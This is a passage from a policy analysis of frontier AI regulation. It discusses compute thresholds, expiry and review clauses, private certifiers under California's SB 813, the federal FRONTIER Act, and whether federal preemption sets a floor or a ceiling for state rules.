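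The downside of an expiry date also depends on what replaces the law. Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers when the federal duties lapsed, so a member like Evans, who mainly wants to spare developers from many different state laws, would have had a reason to support renewal.

A stricter fallback wouldn't necessarily protect the law. Suppose the threshold would drop to 10^25 if the legislature failed to agree. Clark and Davis would rather have no rule than 10^25, so if Evans chaired the committee, he could use the deadline to get the law repealed under simple majority rule.

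A compulsory review keeps the law in force while someone examines it. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 but changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that 90 per cent led the agencies to revise, clarify or remove text. A duty to review can therefore lead to almost no change or a lot of it, though the difference doesn't prove that the agencies in the second study took the job more seriously, because they may have chosen different kinds of rules to review.

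Those agencies could change their own rules, while California's department can only advise. The FRONTIER Act requires a review every two years, but efficiency would improve ninefold between reviews if it triples annually. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit finding expire automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. Similarly, the agency could be required to reconsider the threshold immediately if a model below 10^26 passed a stated test of its ability to help make a biological weapon.

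### Private certifiers

Private bodies can update their tests without waiting for a legislature or an agency. Ball would let developers choose among several such bodies, which the government would authorise and supervise. A developer that met its chosen body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Competition might produce better tests, but it could also reward bodies that were easy to satisfy, so Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

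California considered a similar bargain. An early version of SB 813, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. In a lawsuit over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise.

Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs a state agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations by January 2028 and review those criteria regularly. Developers don't have to hire these organisations. In a lawsuit, an audit under the new standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case.

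*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a voluntary, flexible framework. The law contains no compute, capability or entity threshold, so there is none to update. But because it is voluntary, the developers with the most to hide can decline to take part. The state Senate approved the final amendments 37 to 0, which suggests that opponents no longer saw much to fear.

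Under SB 813, a developer may pay its assessor reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. An assessor that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a separate body to oversee the auditors.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require the largest developers to undergo outside verification. A private verifier would have to explain how its tests would keep up with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if its methods became obsolete. The tests could therefore change quickly, but verifiers couldn't extend them to a developer below the statutory thresholds, even if those thresholds covered the wrong companies.

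### Floors, ceilings and the states

Federal preemption also determines who can change a threshold. A federal floor lets states adopt stricter rules but not weaker ones, while a federal ceiling bars them from adopting stricter rules. Suppose Congress set a 10^26 threshold, and improved training methods then made 10^25.5 the best choice. California could adopt that lower, stricter threshold for developers that do business there if the federal rule were a floor, but only Congress or a federal agency could make the change if it were a ceiling.

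A floor in effect lets states tighten the rule but not loosen it. If developers followed the strictest large state's rule everywhere, California's change could produce the whole $400 million national gain in the illustrative example. But if California had adopted 10^25 before training methods improved, the nationwide loss would have been $640 million a year, and much of it could have fallen on people who can't vote in California.

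That danger is the best argument for a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wants one national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of the bills presumably had nothing to do with compute thresholds. According to Keith, the association's chief executive also argues that inconsistent state laws hurt small businesses most. That argument is weaker for frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to large developers.

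The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties for anyone who builds or trains an AI model, including developers that the federal duties don't cover. If a company trained a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, the federal duties wouldn't apply to it, and its state couldn't add duties of these kinds.

Because the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold for those duties, this would mean that only Congress could do so, by passing a new law. She could still raise the threshold and exempt more developers without a vote. If she raised it to 10^27, the newly exempt developers would have no comparable state duties either.

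Representative Trahan's proposed floor would let California, New York and Illinois keep their thresholds at 10^26 even if a federal official raised the federal one. More states may soon be willing to use such a power, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan hasn't yet released the text of her revision, so it isn't clear whether the Under Secretary would still be able to raise the thresholds but not lower them.
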